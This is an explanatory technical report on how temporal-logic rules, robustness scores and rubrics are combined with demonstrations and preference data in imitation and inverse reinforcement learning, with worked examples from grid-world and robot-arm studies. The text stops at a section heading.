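# Written rules combined with demonstrations and feedback in machine learning

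## What examples, feedback and written rules tell a learner

A machine-learning system can learn a task from recorded examples of the wanted behaviour, from people's judgements of which behaviour is better, or from an explicit statement of what it must and must not do. The statement may be a logical formula, a ranked traffic rule, a checklist, or a constitution, which is a developer's written account of the character and conduct it wants from its language model. Knowledge of the task that a learner receives in addition to its training examples is called side information. Researchers have added written rules to the training of robots, driving software and language models, largely because examples and rules fail in different ways. Examples don't show which of their details mattered, and a rule covers only what its author thought to write down.

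### Learning from demonstrations and judgements

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) gave two robot arms, one simulated and one real, a task much like carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop, to a waiting person.

A demonstration is a recorded example of the wanted behaviour. Here, a person guides the arm by hand along a path that curves around the laptop, while a computer logs the arm's position at each step. Imitation learning trains a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions, to reproduce such recordings. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each logged situation as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output.

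Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue. Hwang and colleagues use a common version, which assumes that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The learner searches for the reward function that makes the recorded paths most probable, then plans the path that earns the most reward. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) traces behavioural cloning to work by Pomerleau in 1989 and inverse reinforcement learning to Ng and Russell in 2000.

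Preference data record which of two behaviours a person judges better, for example after watching two recordings of the arm. A reward model trained on many such choices learns to score the preferred path in each pair higher, and the policy then trains to earn high scores. Hwang and colleagues note that people find comparisons easier to give than demonstrations, but each comparison carries at most one bit of information, and learning a single reward function often takes thousands of comparisons.

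### Small errors and unfamiliar states

If the arm drifts two centimetres towards the laptop, where the demonstrator never moved it, no recording shows how to bring it back. With no example to follow, the policy may produce a movement that takes the arm even further from the recorded situations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot's camera shows scenes that were absent from its training. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those met in use.

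Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, calculate how mistakes can accumulate when a policy imitates an expert. A policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits would make about Tε mistakes in a task of T steps if its errors did not affect later situations. Because they do, it can make as many as T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as 10 instead of 0.1.

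In their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for every state the learner reached, and the learner trains again with these answers added to its data. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the learner's errors within a few steps. The expert must stay available throughout training.

The problem is worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from expert data, including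 inverse reinforcement learning, as long as the policy it produces is smooth and deterministic. The proof does not cover two popular designs, policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) and diffusion policies, which generate actions by a random process. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why robot builders adopted these techniques than for judging current robots.

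High scores under familiar conditions are a poor guide to how well current robot-control models work when conditions change. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On 40 simulated tasks, the models succeeded in 79–97% of undisturbed attempts. Under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and reworded instructions, success fell to 40–63%. Partly blocking the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of its normal rate on average. The benchmark weights all disturbances equally and includes deliberately severe ones, so these figures do not predict failure rates in a particular workplace.

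### Several rules fit the same examples

A learner can also copy every demonstration perfectly and still have learned the wrong thing. The curved path around the laptop fits the rules "avoid the laptop", "stay close to the person" and "move in curves" equally well. Another hundred recordings at the same desk would not show which rule is right. Only a new arrangement of the objects would, and the robot doesn't encounter one until it is already in use.

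Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such a mistake in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They trained a robot policy on demonstrations of instruction C filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of instruction D filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. The policy had learned to select its behaviour by the camera angle instead of the instruction.

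According to their analysis, more data alone does not fix this. For two sets of data with no overlap in either the relevant factor (say, the object's position) or the irrelevant one (the viewpoint), the statistical link between the factors is 4/(C + 4), where C measures the variety within the sets in bits. The link is 1 when there is no variety, meaning viewpoint predicts position perfectly, and it drops to 0.25 at 12 bits. More recordings of the same kind do not change C, so they do not weaken the link.

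Coincidences of this sort can make a robot fail at its task. In an experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement happened to occur more often in front of a particular background colour. The robot partly followed the colour and succeeded 44% of the time. After the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations, it succeeded 84% of the time. They used no written rule, so better data may be an alternative to a rule for repairing this kind of fault. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) describes a related problem in driving software. A planner that imitates human drivers can score well by extending the car's own recent motion, but it may then plan an unreasonable path when the car needs to turn to reach its destination.

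Inferring a reward does not remove the ambiguity. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, used inverse reinforcement learning on a small grid world in which an agent should reach a charging tile without touching lava. The inferred reward worked on the original map. After the researchers removed one charging tile, the path with the highest total reward ran through the lava, because the learner had represented the prohibition on lava as a penalty that other rewards could outweigh.

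### Requirements that a program can check

A formal specification is a requirement written so that a program can check whether a behaviour meets it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define it as a set of allowed traces, where a trace is a complete sequence of states and actions. A trace scores 1 if it is in the set and 0 if it is not. A route through lava scores 0 no matter how quickly it reaches the charger. The definition also covers traces that nobody has demonstrated.

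There are too many allowed traces to list, so engineers describe them in a logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses a few operators to combine statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the cup is near the laptop". *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the standard set of operators, which this report applies to the cup.

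| Operator | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| not | ¬near | The cup is not near the laptop now |
| and | upright ∧ ¬near | The cup is upright and not near the laptop |
| if, then | spill ⇒ stopped | If coffee has spilled, the arm is at rest |
| next | X upright | The cup is upright at the next step |
| until | ¬release U arrived | The gripper does not release the cup before it arrives, and the cup does arrive |
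| eventually | F delivered | At some point the person has the cup |
| always | G ¬near | The cup is never near the laptop |

Temporal operators can be nested. For example, G(spill ⇒ F wiped) requires that every spill is eventually followed by wiping. Many such formulas depend on earlier events, but an ordinary reward depends only on the present state. One solution is to add a record of progress through the formula to the learner's state.

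The order of the symbols in a formula can change its meaning. In one example, Tumova and colleagues want a robot to avoid an epoxy floor, but the formula they print contains ¬G epoxy. That means "not always on the epoxy", and a robot can satisfy it by leaving the epoxy once. The intended rule is G ¬epoxy, "always not on the epoxy". A program would have enforced the printed version without detecting the mistake.

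Even a correct formula can leave out most of the task. A robot that never moves satisfies G ¬near ("never be near"), and so does one that pours the coffee on the floor at the far end of the desk. Demonstrations supply the missing details, such as how to grip a cup, how fast to move, and where people like to be handed the cup.

### How far a behaviour is from breaking a rule

Linear temporal logic (LTL) determines only whether a trajectory satisfies a formula. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities and time limits, so it can express "deliver the cup within ten seconds" using the operator F ("eventually") with the interval [0, 10]. STL also gives each trajectory a number called robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it.

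If a robot is given the rule "always stay at least 1 m away from the laptop", and four measurements along its path give distances of 1.4, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 m, subtracting the required 1 m leaves margins of 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is −0.1, which means the robot broke the rule by 10 cm. "Eventually" takes the largest, so the much weaker rule "be at least 1 m away at some point" has a robustness of 0.4. "And" takes the smaller robustness of its two parts, and "not" reverses the sign.

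The number doesn't reflect duration, so a robot that stays at 0.9 m for the whole trip gets the same −0.1 as one that dips to 0.9 m for an instant. A formula that combines a distance in metres with a tilt in degrees compares unlike quantities unless its author rescales them first.

Robustness is useful in training because it gives an optimiser a direction for improvement. The exact minimum is awkward to optimise because it depends on a single moment, and which moment that is can change suddenly. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) describes smooth substitutes with adjustable sharpness. For the four margins above, one of these formulas gives −1.20 at a sharpness of 1 and −0.107 at a sharpness of 10. Designers commonly start with a low sharpness and raise it during training, so the learner is at first trained on only an approximation of the written rule.

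A rubric is a checklist of criteria, often weighted, that a judge uses to score an answer or a behaviour. Developers also use rubrics to train language models, and the judge may be a person or another language model. An item might read "the robot kept a considerate distance from the laptop". Someone must decide what counts as considerate, and whether to measure from the cup or from the elbow of the robot's arm.

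Hwang and colleagues gave a language model vague commands such as "Stay away", each with a demonstration, and asked it what the person had meant. It recovered the intended command 76.4% of the time, in a test with only six simple preferences and three objects to choose from. A formal specification also depends on interpretation, but an engineer does it earlier, by setting the minimum distance at one metre, choosing the points to measure between, and trusting a sensor. If the sensor reads 0.9 m when the true distance is 1.1 m, the program will report a violation that never happened. A checklist can include qualities that no sensor measures, such as whether the robot handed over the cup politely.

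### Where a rule can enter

The same sentence about the laptop can reach a learning system at several points:

- The learner's state. The designer adds a memory of which parts of the rule the robot has already fulfilled or broken.
- The training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. A violation adds a penalty to the ordinary error of imitation.
- The policy's input. The robot receives the rule as an instruction or a signal while it works.
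- A correction at run time. A separate program checks the planned movement and changes it before the arm carries it out.
- The score. The rule ranks demonstrations or finished attempts, or supplies part of the reward.
- The training text. A language model trains on documents that state or explain the rule.

Where a rule is applied affects what it can accomplish. A rule applied through the loss, the score or the training text only shapes the policy, which may still break the rule in situations unlike those in training. A run-time correction acts in the current situation, but it needs sensors good enough to detect the violation and a safe alternative to switch to. A rule in the input depends on the policy's attention to it. Chen and colleagues found that distracting text in the instruction left one of their seven models with 0.4% of its normal success, while several others kept more than 60%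 of theirs.

### Repair, disagreement and precedence

Whether a rule was worth adding depends first on whether it fixed a failure that the learner made in new situations when trained by imitation alone. A fair test compares the same learner with and without the rule, in conditions that the demonstrations did not cover. Knowing where demonstrated or preferred behaviour violated the rule is equally important. If there were no such conflicts, the experiment can show little about whether the rule or the examples prevailed, and who or what decided it.

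*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) describes an early experiment that combined written rules with demonstrations. Users demonstrated paths to a goal by clicking on small grids with obstacles. The researchers wrote one hard rule, "always avoid obstacles", and two soft ones, "eventually reach the goal" and "reach it quickly". On a 5 × 5 grid, their method needed three demonstrations, one of which hit an obstacle, while a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning needed at least 60 flawless ones to recover an approximate reward. In a similar game, agents still reached the goal after the researchers moved the hazards.

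The evidence for repair is encouraging but limited. The standard method never received the rules, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the algorithm from the benefit of the extra information. The agents also kept learning on the new maps, and the researchers checked compliance by observing runs but did not prove it.

The method handled disagreements between demonstrations and the hard rule explicitly, and was designed to give the rule priority. When a demonstration hit an obstacle, the method penalised only the offending steps and gave the others a reward of zero, since they might still belong to a good path. During training, any attempt that broke the rule ended at once.

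That arrangement is sensible when the rule is right. Hwang and colleagues tested a case in which the rule was sometimes wrong. Their language model took an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and listed which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. One version of the system deleted every number the list left out. The other kept all the numbers but penalised the reward model when its output depended on numbers off the list. With perfect lists, both versions beat a system that received the instruction only as an input. With the language model's own lists, which contained errors, the penalty version kept its advantage but the deletion version performed poorly. More demonstrations did not help the deletion version, because it had deleted the data that could have corrected the mistakes.

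## A logic formula added to inverse reinforcement learning in a grid world

Inverse reinforcement learning can reduce a prohibition to a penalty, as it did with the lava in the small grid world of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. In the same year, Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, gave a learner a prohibition written as an LTL formula, along with demonstrations. The learner searched for a reward and a policy that fitted both. Because the map had only 100 cells and the researchers knew the effect of every move, they could calculate the probability of success from each starting cell.

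The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 map. It must visit two green cells in either order and finish at a yellow cell, without touching a red one. All the demonstrations start at the same blue cell and complete the task. None enters the upper right corner, so an agent that starts there has no example to follow.

### The task as a formula

The formula has three parts:

- Start: ¬red ∧ ¬yellow. The agent does not begin on a red or yellow cell.
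- Safety: ¬red U yellow. It touches no red cell before it reaches yellow.
- Goals: (¬yellow U (F green1 ∧ F green2)) ∧ F yellow. It visits both green cells and then the yellow one.

The complete rule is start ⇒ (safety ∧ goals). It belongs to co-safe LTL, a subset of LTL in which a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to confirm that a path satisfies the formula. This restriction suits demonstrations because they are finite.

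The goals part of the formula is weaker than intended. "F green1 ∧ F green2" is already true at the first step of any path that visits both green cells at some time, so the "until" does not rule out a path that goes through yellow first and the green cells afterwards. This does no harm here, because an agent cannot leave the yellow cell. On a map with an exit from yellow, the goals part would have to be (¬yellow U green1) ∧ (¬yellow U green2) ∧ F yellow.

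### From the formula to a memory

A standard procedure turns a co-safe formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and exactly one next state for each input. The input here is the colour of the cell that the agent enters. Six states are enough for this task:

| State | What has happened so far | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | No green, yellow or red cell yet | Green 1 leads to q1, green 2 to q2, yellow or red to failure |
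| q1 | Green 1 only | Green 2 leads to q3, yellow or red to failure |
| q2 | Green 2 only | Green 1 leads to q3, yellow or red to failure |
| q3 | Both green cells | Yellow leads to success, red to failure |
| Success | Both green cells, then yellow, no red | Nothing |
| Failure | Red, or yellow too early | Nothing |

A path that crosses white, green 2, white, green 1 and yellow takes the automaton through q0, q2, q2, q3 and success.

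The next step is to combine the automaton and the map into a model called the product. Each state of the product pairs a cell with an automaton state, so there are at most 100 × 6 = 600 states. When the agent moves, the cell changes as it would on the ordinary map, and the automaton state changes according to the colour of the new cell. The demonstrations need no extra labels, because a program can run each recorded path through the automaton to find the automaton state at each step.

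The automaton state records the agent's progress, which an ordinary reward does not. An agent standing between a green cell and the yellow one should turn towards the green cell if it has not yet been there, and towards the yellow cell if it has. A policy that depends only on the agent's current cell must treat both cases alike. In the product of the grid world and the automaton, they are different states, so the learner can give each its own reward and action.

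### Putting the formula into the objective

Wen, Papusha and Topcu built on a method called maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. The reward for a move is a weighted sum of five features, and the learner's job is to find the weights:

- Demonstrated move: 1 if the demonstrations contain this move from this state, otherwise 0.
- Finishing: the probability that the move completes the task.
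- Progress: the probability that the move reaches q2 or q3 for the first time.
- Avoiding red: minus the probability that the move enters a red cell.
- Saving time: −1 for every move before the end.

For given weights, the policy chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the expected total reward after that action, with later rewards counting slightly less. The learner adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, by minimising their negative log-likelihood, J(demo).

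The formula adds a second term. For each state of the product, the learner computes y, the probability that the current policy will satisfy the formula from there. This is 1 at success and 0 wherever success is out of reach. Everywhere else it is the average of y over the possible next states, weighted by how likely the policy and the map make each one. The learner then minimises

J = J(demo) − μ × (sum of y over all starting states).

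μ sets how much satisfying the formula counts relative to resembling the demonstrations. With μ = 0.01, raising the probability of success from 0.5 to 1 at each of ten starting cells lowers J by 0.05, the same amount as making the whole set of demonstrations about 5% more probable.

### What each addition achieved

The researchers trained the learner under three conditions: with demonstrations only, with the automaton added, and with the formula also in the objective. Wen's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications* (Wen, 2019), gives the learned weights and the probabilities of success:

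| | Demonstrations only | Automaton added | Formula also in the objective (μ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on demonstrated move | 8.52 | 9.61 | 10.20 |
| Weight on finishing | 4.27 | 2.31 | 1.89 |
| Weight on progress | −0.04 | 2.74 | 3.96 |
| Weight on avoiding red | −0.82 | −0.01 | 8.19 |
| Weight on saving time | 3.73 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| Success from the worst starting cell | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.430 | 0.962 |
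| Average success over starting cells | 0.304 | 0.954 | 0.999 |

A learner given only demonstrations could not compute the finishing and progress features, which depend on the automaton. The researchers replaced these features with the probabilities of reaching the yellow cell and a green cell.

This learner did well in the lower right of the map, where it could easily join a demonstrated path, and did worst in the upper middle, where demonstrations were scarce. Its weight on avoiding red had the wrong sign, so, other things being equal, it was about 2.3 times as likely to step onto a red cell as onto a non-red one.

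The baseline had a feature for red cells, so it could represent the prohibition, but it lacked evidence that the prohibition mattered. The weight of 8.52 on the demonstrated-move feature makes a demonstrated move about 5,000 times as likely as an otherwise equal alternative. This accounts for the demonstrations almost completely and leaves little for the other features to explain. Wen, Papusha and Topcu call this overfitting. Their choice of features is partly to blame, and a baseline without the demonstrated-move feature might have generalised better.

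Adding the automaton raised average success from 0.304 to 0.954. The weight on avoiding red was still close to zero, but the agent now had an indirect reason to avoid red cells, because entering one led to the failure state, where it could no longer earn anything for finishing. Performance was weakest in the upper right corner, which no demonstration had covered. The automaton added both a memory and two better features, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

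Results in the corner improved once the formula was part of the objective. The weight on avoiding red rose to 8.19, which makes a step into red about 3,600 times less likely than an otherwise equal step. The lowest probability of success anywhere on the map rose from 0.430 to 0.962. This is strong evidence that the rule corrected a failure of imitation in unfamiliar states, although training maximised the same quantity the researchers used as the score.

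Adding the formula barely reduced the resemblance to the demonstrations. Wen reports that when the researchers varied μ between 0.0001 and 0.1, J(demo) stayed between 11.5 and 12.1, while success changed a great deal. Many different rewards explained the recorded paths about equally well, and the formula selected one that also worked elsewhere.

The experiment is much less informative about which source takes precedence. The method assumes that every demonstration obeys the formula, so the two sources never conflicted. If they had, the outcome would have depended on μ, because the formula is only a term in a sum and the demonstrations would outweigh it if μ were small enough.

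### Leaving out part of the rule

People who write rules can forget some, so Wen, Papusha and Topcu also deleted the safety part of the formula, retrained the learner, and scored it against the complete formula. The demonstrations mostly made up for the missing part. The learner still avoided red from most starting cells, and overall it did only slightly worse than with the complete formula. It did much worse from some cells close to obstacles, such as the one in row 7, column 5.

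They could do so because red cells are bad at every stage of the task. The learner already had a feature for entering red, and a single weight on it can express that. Omitting the green cells from the formula would be different, because the automaton would then have no states to record which of them the agent had visited.

Suppose every demonstrator crosses one white cell twice, going left towards a green cell the first time and right towards the yellow cell the second time. Without the memory, the recordings show the same state with "left" half the time and "right" the other half, so the policy that best fits them chooses between the two at random on every visit. Adjusting the reward doesn't help, because the reward depends on the same incomplete state and is the same on both visits. More demonstrations wouldn't help either, because they would show the same even split.

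A learner can recover the missing memory if it can also find out which sequences of places complete the task. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the learner starts without a formula and reconstructs the automaton by sending queries to the demonstrator. Each query is a sequence of places to visit. The demonstrator checks in the simulated environment whether the sequence completes the task, and records demonstrations of those that do.

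The hardest of the three tasks was to fly over regions of buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any other order counted as failure. One of the learner's early automata accepted the correct order but also accepted sequences with a detour that made the task fail. Successful demonstrations could not have exposed that mistake. The learner found such errors by comparing its automaton's predictions with the results of simulated runs, and it reached the right automaton for every task within three rounds.

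Memarian and colleagues then tested the policies on ten new, randomly generated maps. On the hardest task, the learner with the reconstructed automaton succeeded in 96% of attempts, while a learner with no memory succeeded in 0.3%. A third learner, which had one memory bit for each of the four types of region, succeeded in 11%. The researchers attribute its failures to the task's repeated visit to the buildings, which the bits cannot record because the bit for buildings is already set. On a simpler task, the learner with four bits succeeded in 93% of attempts and the one with the automaton in 95%.

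### From new starting cells to new maps

Wen, Papusha and Topcu tested their learner from a new starting point, the upper right corner, but on the same map, and they tried only one small task. Their method also needs the probability of every outcome of every move, both to infer the reward and to compute y.

Wen addressed new maps in a later chapter of the dissertation. The agent had to reach three objects in a fixed order without touching an obstacle. A neural network computed the reward from the colours of the nine cells around the agent, the automaton state and the action. The automaton served as memory, but the objective had no term for satisfying the rule. Wen trained the learner on one map with 100 demonstrations, then placed the objects and obstacles at random.

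Inverse reinforcement learning with the automaton succeeded almost every time on the new maps. Without the automaton, it failed even on the training map. A policy trained by behavioural cloning with the same automaton did well on the training map but poorly on the new ones, so having the automaton was not enough to make direct imitation transfer. However, the comparison favours the reward learner, because it knew the dynamics of each new map and could use its reward to compute a new plan, while the cloned policy was applied unchanged.

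Wen also removed the prohibition on obstacles from this automaton. Success on new maps fell, especially with few demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the learner could still infer that obstacles were bad. For this kind of rule, which applies equally at every stage, the written rule and additional demonstrations could partly substitute for each other.

### When the learner sees less than the demonstrator

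A person steering a robot often knows more about its surroundings than its sensors can detect. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) adapted the combination of a logic formula and demonstrations to this situation in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*. Their learner receives only observations, such as whether there are walls next to it, which may be the same in several places.

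Djeumou and colleagues also changed how the formula affects learning. Wen, Papusha and Topcu reward every increase in the probability of satisfying the formula, whereas Djeumou and colleagues require the policy to satisfy it with at least a threshold probability λ. Above that threshold, the formula no longer affects the choice of policy. Among the policies that meet the requirement, the method looks for one that matches the average features of the demonstrations and otherwise acts as randomly as possible.

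The program enforces the requirement less strictly than the mathematical formulation does. A strict threshold could make an intermediate calculation impossible to solve, so the solver may fall short of it, with a penalty of 10 times the shortfall. For example, when λ is 0.9, a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 incurs a penalty of 1. The solver can return a policy that misses the threshold if the reward for imitating the demonstrations is large enough.

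One of their tests was a 14-cell maze in which six corridor cells looked identical to the learner. The formula required the learner to avoid two bad cells with a probability of at least 0.9. The researchers compared ten demonstrations from an expert who could see the whole maze with ten from an expert with a limited view. Without the formula or any memory, the learner earned 57% less reward when it learned from the expert with the full view, who could act differently in corridors that the learner could not tell apart. A general-purpose memory with ten states, not derived from the formula, reduced the loss to 18%, while with the formula the loss almost disappeared.

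The value of the formula varied across their other tasks:

- Avoid. The agent had to reach an exit without being detected by two patrolling players. Without the formula, it stood still until a player came near, and never learned the task. With the formula "undetected until the exit" and a threshold of 0.98, its policy was optimal.
- Intercept. The agent had to catch a player who was trying to escape. The formula "eventually intercept the player" brought no improvement, because the reward features could already express the same requirement.

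The Intercept result helps explain the others. A formula is worth adding when it contains something the learner can't easily get from its features and demonstrations. In these experiments, the researchers chose both the features and the formula.

A later version, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), moved from grids to a simulated wheeled robot in a village with roads, grass and gravel. An expert drove the robot to a target ten times, preferring roads to grass and grass to gravel, but often crossed gravel. The researchers added the formula ¬gravel U goal with a threshold of 0.9. They read it only as a ban on gravel along the way, but in standard LTL it also requires the robot to reach the goal.

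The robot could see four grid cells in each direction and classified terrain correctly 90% of the time. From starting points not used in the demonstrations, the learner without the formula drove over gravel and the learner with it did not. In this case the rule and the examples conflicted, and the threshold gave priority to the rule.

Djeumou and colleagues reported a 294% difference in total reward. The sentence with this figure attributes the higher reward to the learner without the formula, but the surrounding text makes clear that the formula helped. The size of the gain is not very informative, because it depends on a scoring system that the researchers wrote themselves. They subtracted 30 points for each step on gravel and 2 for each step on grass, and added 50 for reaching the target, so a rule against gravel was bound to do well. The solver also had to be given advance information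 about how the robot moves and how often its sensors err, a requirement that the researchers hoped to remove in later work.

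## Temporal logic used to correct demonstrations for a robot arm

In the grid world, every demonstration obeyed the formula, but people steering a real robot arm are less dependable because their hands shake and the controls lag. Some requirements, such as a speed limit near fragile objects, take one sentence to state but a very large number of recordings to convey. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore started with demonstrations that broke a rule. They wrote the rule in LTL and trained a neural network to produce movements that satisfied it while staying close to the demonstrations.

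### How the robot represents a movement

The network does not choose an action at every step. It receives the start position, the goal and the positions of nearby objects, and it outputs the settings of one complete movement, in a format called a dynamic movement primitive. The gripper's acceleration is the sum of two terms:

acceleration = α(β(goal − position) − velocity) + f(x)

The first term works like a damped spring that pulls the gripper to the goal. The second, f(x), bends the path. It is a weighted sum of simple functions, and the network outputs the weights. The variable x starts at 1 and decays towards 0, and f shrinks with it, so the gripper reaches the goal whatever the weights are. *BT-TL-DMPs* (2025) still uses this format, combining it with STL and with behaviour trees, which divide a task into modules.

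The imitation loss is the average squared distance between the learned path and the demonstrated one, compared step by step. A path with the right shape but different timing therefore has a nonzero loss.

### From a formula to a loss

Innes and Ramamoorthy turn the formula into a rule loss, which resembles STL robustness with the sign reversed and negative values set to zero. A path that satisfies the rule by a wide margin scores no better than one that barely satisfies it, so only the imitation loss distinguishes between paths that satisfy the rule.

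Suppose the gripper's height must never exceed 0.75, and it is 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.74 at four points on the path. The violations are 0, 0.03, 0.08 and 0. Because violations are positive here, "always" takes the largest value, 0.08, and "eventually" takes the smallest, 0.

To make these operations differentiable, Innes and Ramamoorthy replace the maximum with

soft maximum = γ ln(exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ))

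and use the same formula with the signs reversed for the minimum. For the four violations above, γ = 0.05 gives 0.109, and the two offending points both influence the correction. At γ = 0.005, the value in the experiments, the result is 0.080 and almost all the influence comes from the worst point.

Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the same soft maximum in *Differentiable SpaTiaL* and state that, for n values, it exceeds the true maximum by at most γ ln n. For a path of 100 points and γ = 0.005, this bound is 0.023. When a path has no violations, the excess is exactly this large, so the smoothed loss for an "always" rule cannot reach zero. Innes and Ramamoorthy report some losses much smaller than 0.023, so they probably used the exact maximum for scoring.

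### How the weight settles a disagreement

Training minimises

total loss = imitation loss + η × rule loss.

The constant η determines how far the learner departs from the demonstration to satisfy the rule. For example, if a path breaks a rule by one unit, moving it by x units (x ≤ 1) adds x² to the imitation loss and leaves a violation of 1 − x. The total loss is x² + η(1 − x), which is lowest at x = η/2 if η is at most 2.

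| η | Best shift x | Imitation loss | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the weight η is below 2, the corrected path departs from the demonstration but still breaks the rule. If the rule is to avoid an obstacle, the partly corrected path may still hit it. When η is 2 or more, the path satisfies the rule completely, and increasing η further has no effect.

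The threshold is different in the actual method because the imitation loss is an average over the whole path, while an "always" rule depends on the worst point. If removing a violation of depth d means shifting k of 100 points by d, the path satisfies the rule once η reaches about kd/50. For example, an η of 0.2 is enough to shift half the path by 0.2. Innes and Ramamoorthy set η to 1, which strongly favours rules about position.

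### Four rules for computer-generated curves

Their first experiments used random curves of 100 points in a square with sides of length 1, with three objects at random positions. Writing p for the current position and o₂ and o₃ for two of the objects, the rules were:

- Avoid: G(‖p − o₂‖² ≥ 0.1). The path stays clear of object 2.
- Patrol: (F p = o₂) ∧ (F p = o₃). It visits objects 2 and 3.
- Steady: G(0.25 ≤ height ≤ 0.75). It stays within a horizontal band.
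- Slow: G(speed ≤ 0.015). It never exceeds a speed limit.

The network first adapted one demonstration at a time:

| Rule | Imitation loss, without → with the rule | Rule loss, without → with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.0046 → 0.0127 | 0.0695 → 0.0003 |
| Patrol | 0.0035 → 0.0228 | 0.1257 → 0.0228 |
| Steady | 0.0048 → 0.0079 | 0.0272 → 0.0002 |
| Slow | 0.0040 → 0.0045 | 0.0098 → 0.0090 |

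The avoid and steady rules worked almost perfectly but made imitation moderately worse. The patrol rule made it worse still, because the path had to visit two places that the demonstration did not pass through. The paper gives 0.0228 for both of the patrol rule's losses, so one of those figures may be a misprint.

The slow rule hardly worked. Its loss fell by only 8%, although Innes and Ramamoorthy describe the rule loss as almost completely minimised in all four cases. If the reported loss of 0.0090 is correct, the fastest part of the movement was still about 60% over the limit.

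The speed limit is difficult to satisfy for two reasons. First, the movement has a fixed number of steps, so the robot cannot slow down by taking longer. The learned path instead cut a corner, which brought neighbouring points closer together. Second, speeds here are small numbers, so exceeding the limit by 60% adds only 0.009 to the total loss. Dividing speeds by the limit would have raised that to 0.6 without changing what the rule means.

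### Searching for inputs that break the rule

A network that satisfies a rule on its training inputs may break it when an object is in a slightly different place. Innes and Ramamoorthy added an adversarial step, which searches near each training input for a situation in which the rule fails:

1. The program picks a random input that differs from the training input by at most 0.01 in each coordinate.
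2. It adjusts that input ten times to reduce the loss of the negated rule. For the avoid rule, the negation is "at some point, come too close".
3. The network trains to satisfy the rule on the input that the search found and to imitate the demonstration on the original input.

For each rule, they trained networks on 100 demonstrations and measured the average rule loss on 20 unseen inputs:

| Rule | Imitation only | Rule on training inputs | Rule with adversarial search |
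|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Patrol | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
| Avoid | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Slow | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

Models trained by imitation alone repeated the demonstrators' violations on new inputs. Adding the rule without the search reduced the loss by 92% for the steady rule, 70% for patrol, 55% for avoid and 21% for slow. Adding the rule therefore corrected the behaviour in new situations, but only partly for three of the four rules.

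The search made a large difference only for the steady rule, where it reduced the remaining loss tenfold. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that few points in the training curves left the band, so the search supplied cases that the data lacked. The search helped somewhat with the avoid rule, slightly with patrol and almost not at all with slow.

The formulas may explain the patrol result. The opposite of "be exactly at the object" is "be anywhere else", and the loss for that is zero almost everywhere. This gives the search no direction to follow, so only the random choice in the first step can help. For avoid, the negated loss reaches zero as soon as the path comes too close, so it does little to push the search toward a worse violation.

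An average loss does not show how many of the 20 paths obeyed the rule, because a few bad collisions and many slight ones can produce the same figure. The unseen inputs came from the same random generator as the training inputs, and the search covered only 1% of the square's width in each direction. The experiment therefore tested new arrangements similar to those in training and provides little evidence about unfamiliar surroundings.

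### Pouring and reaching with a PR-2

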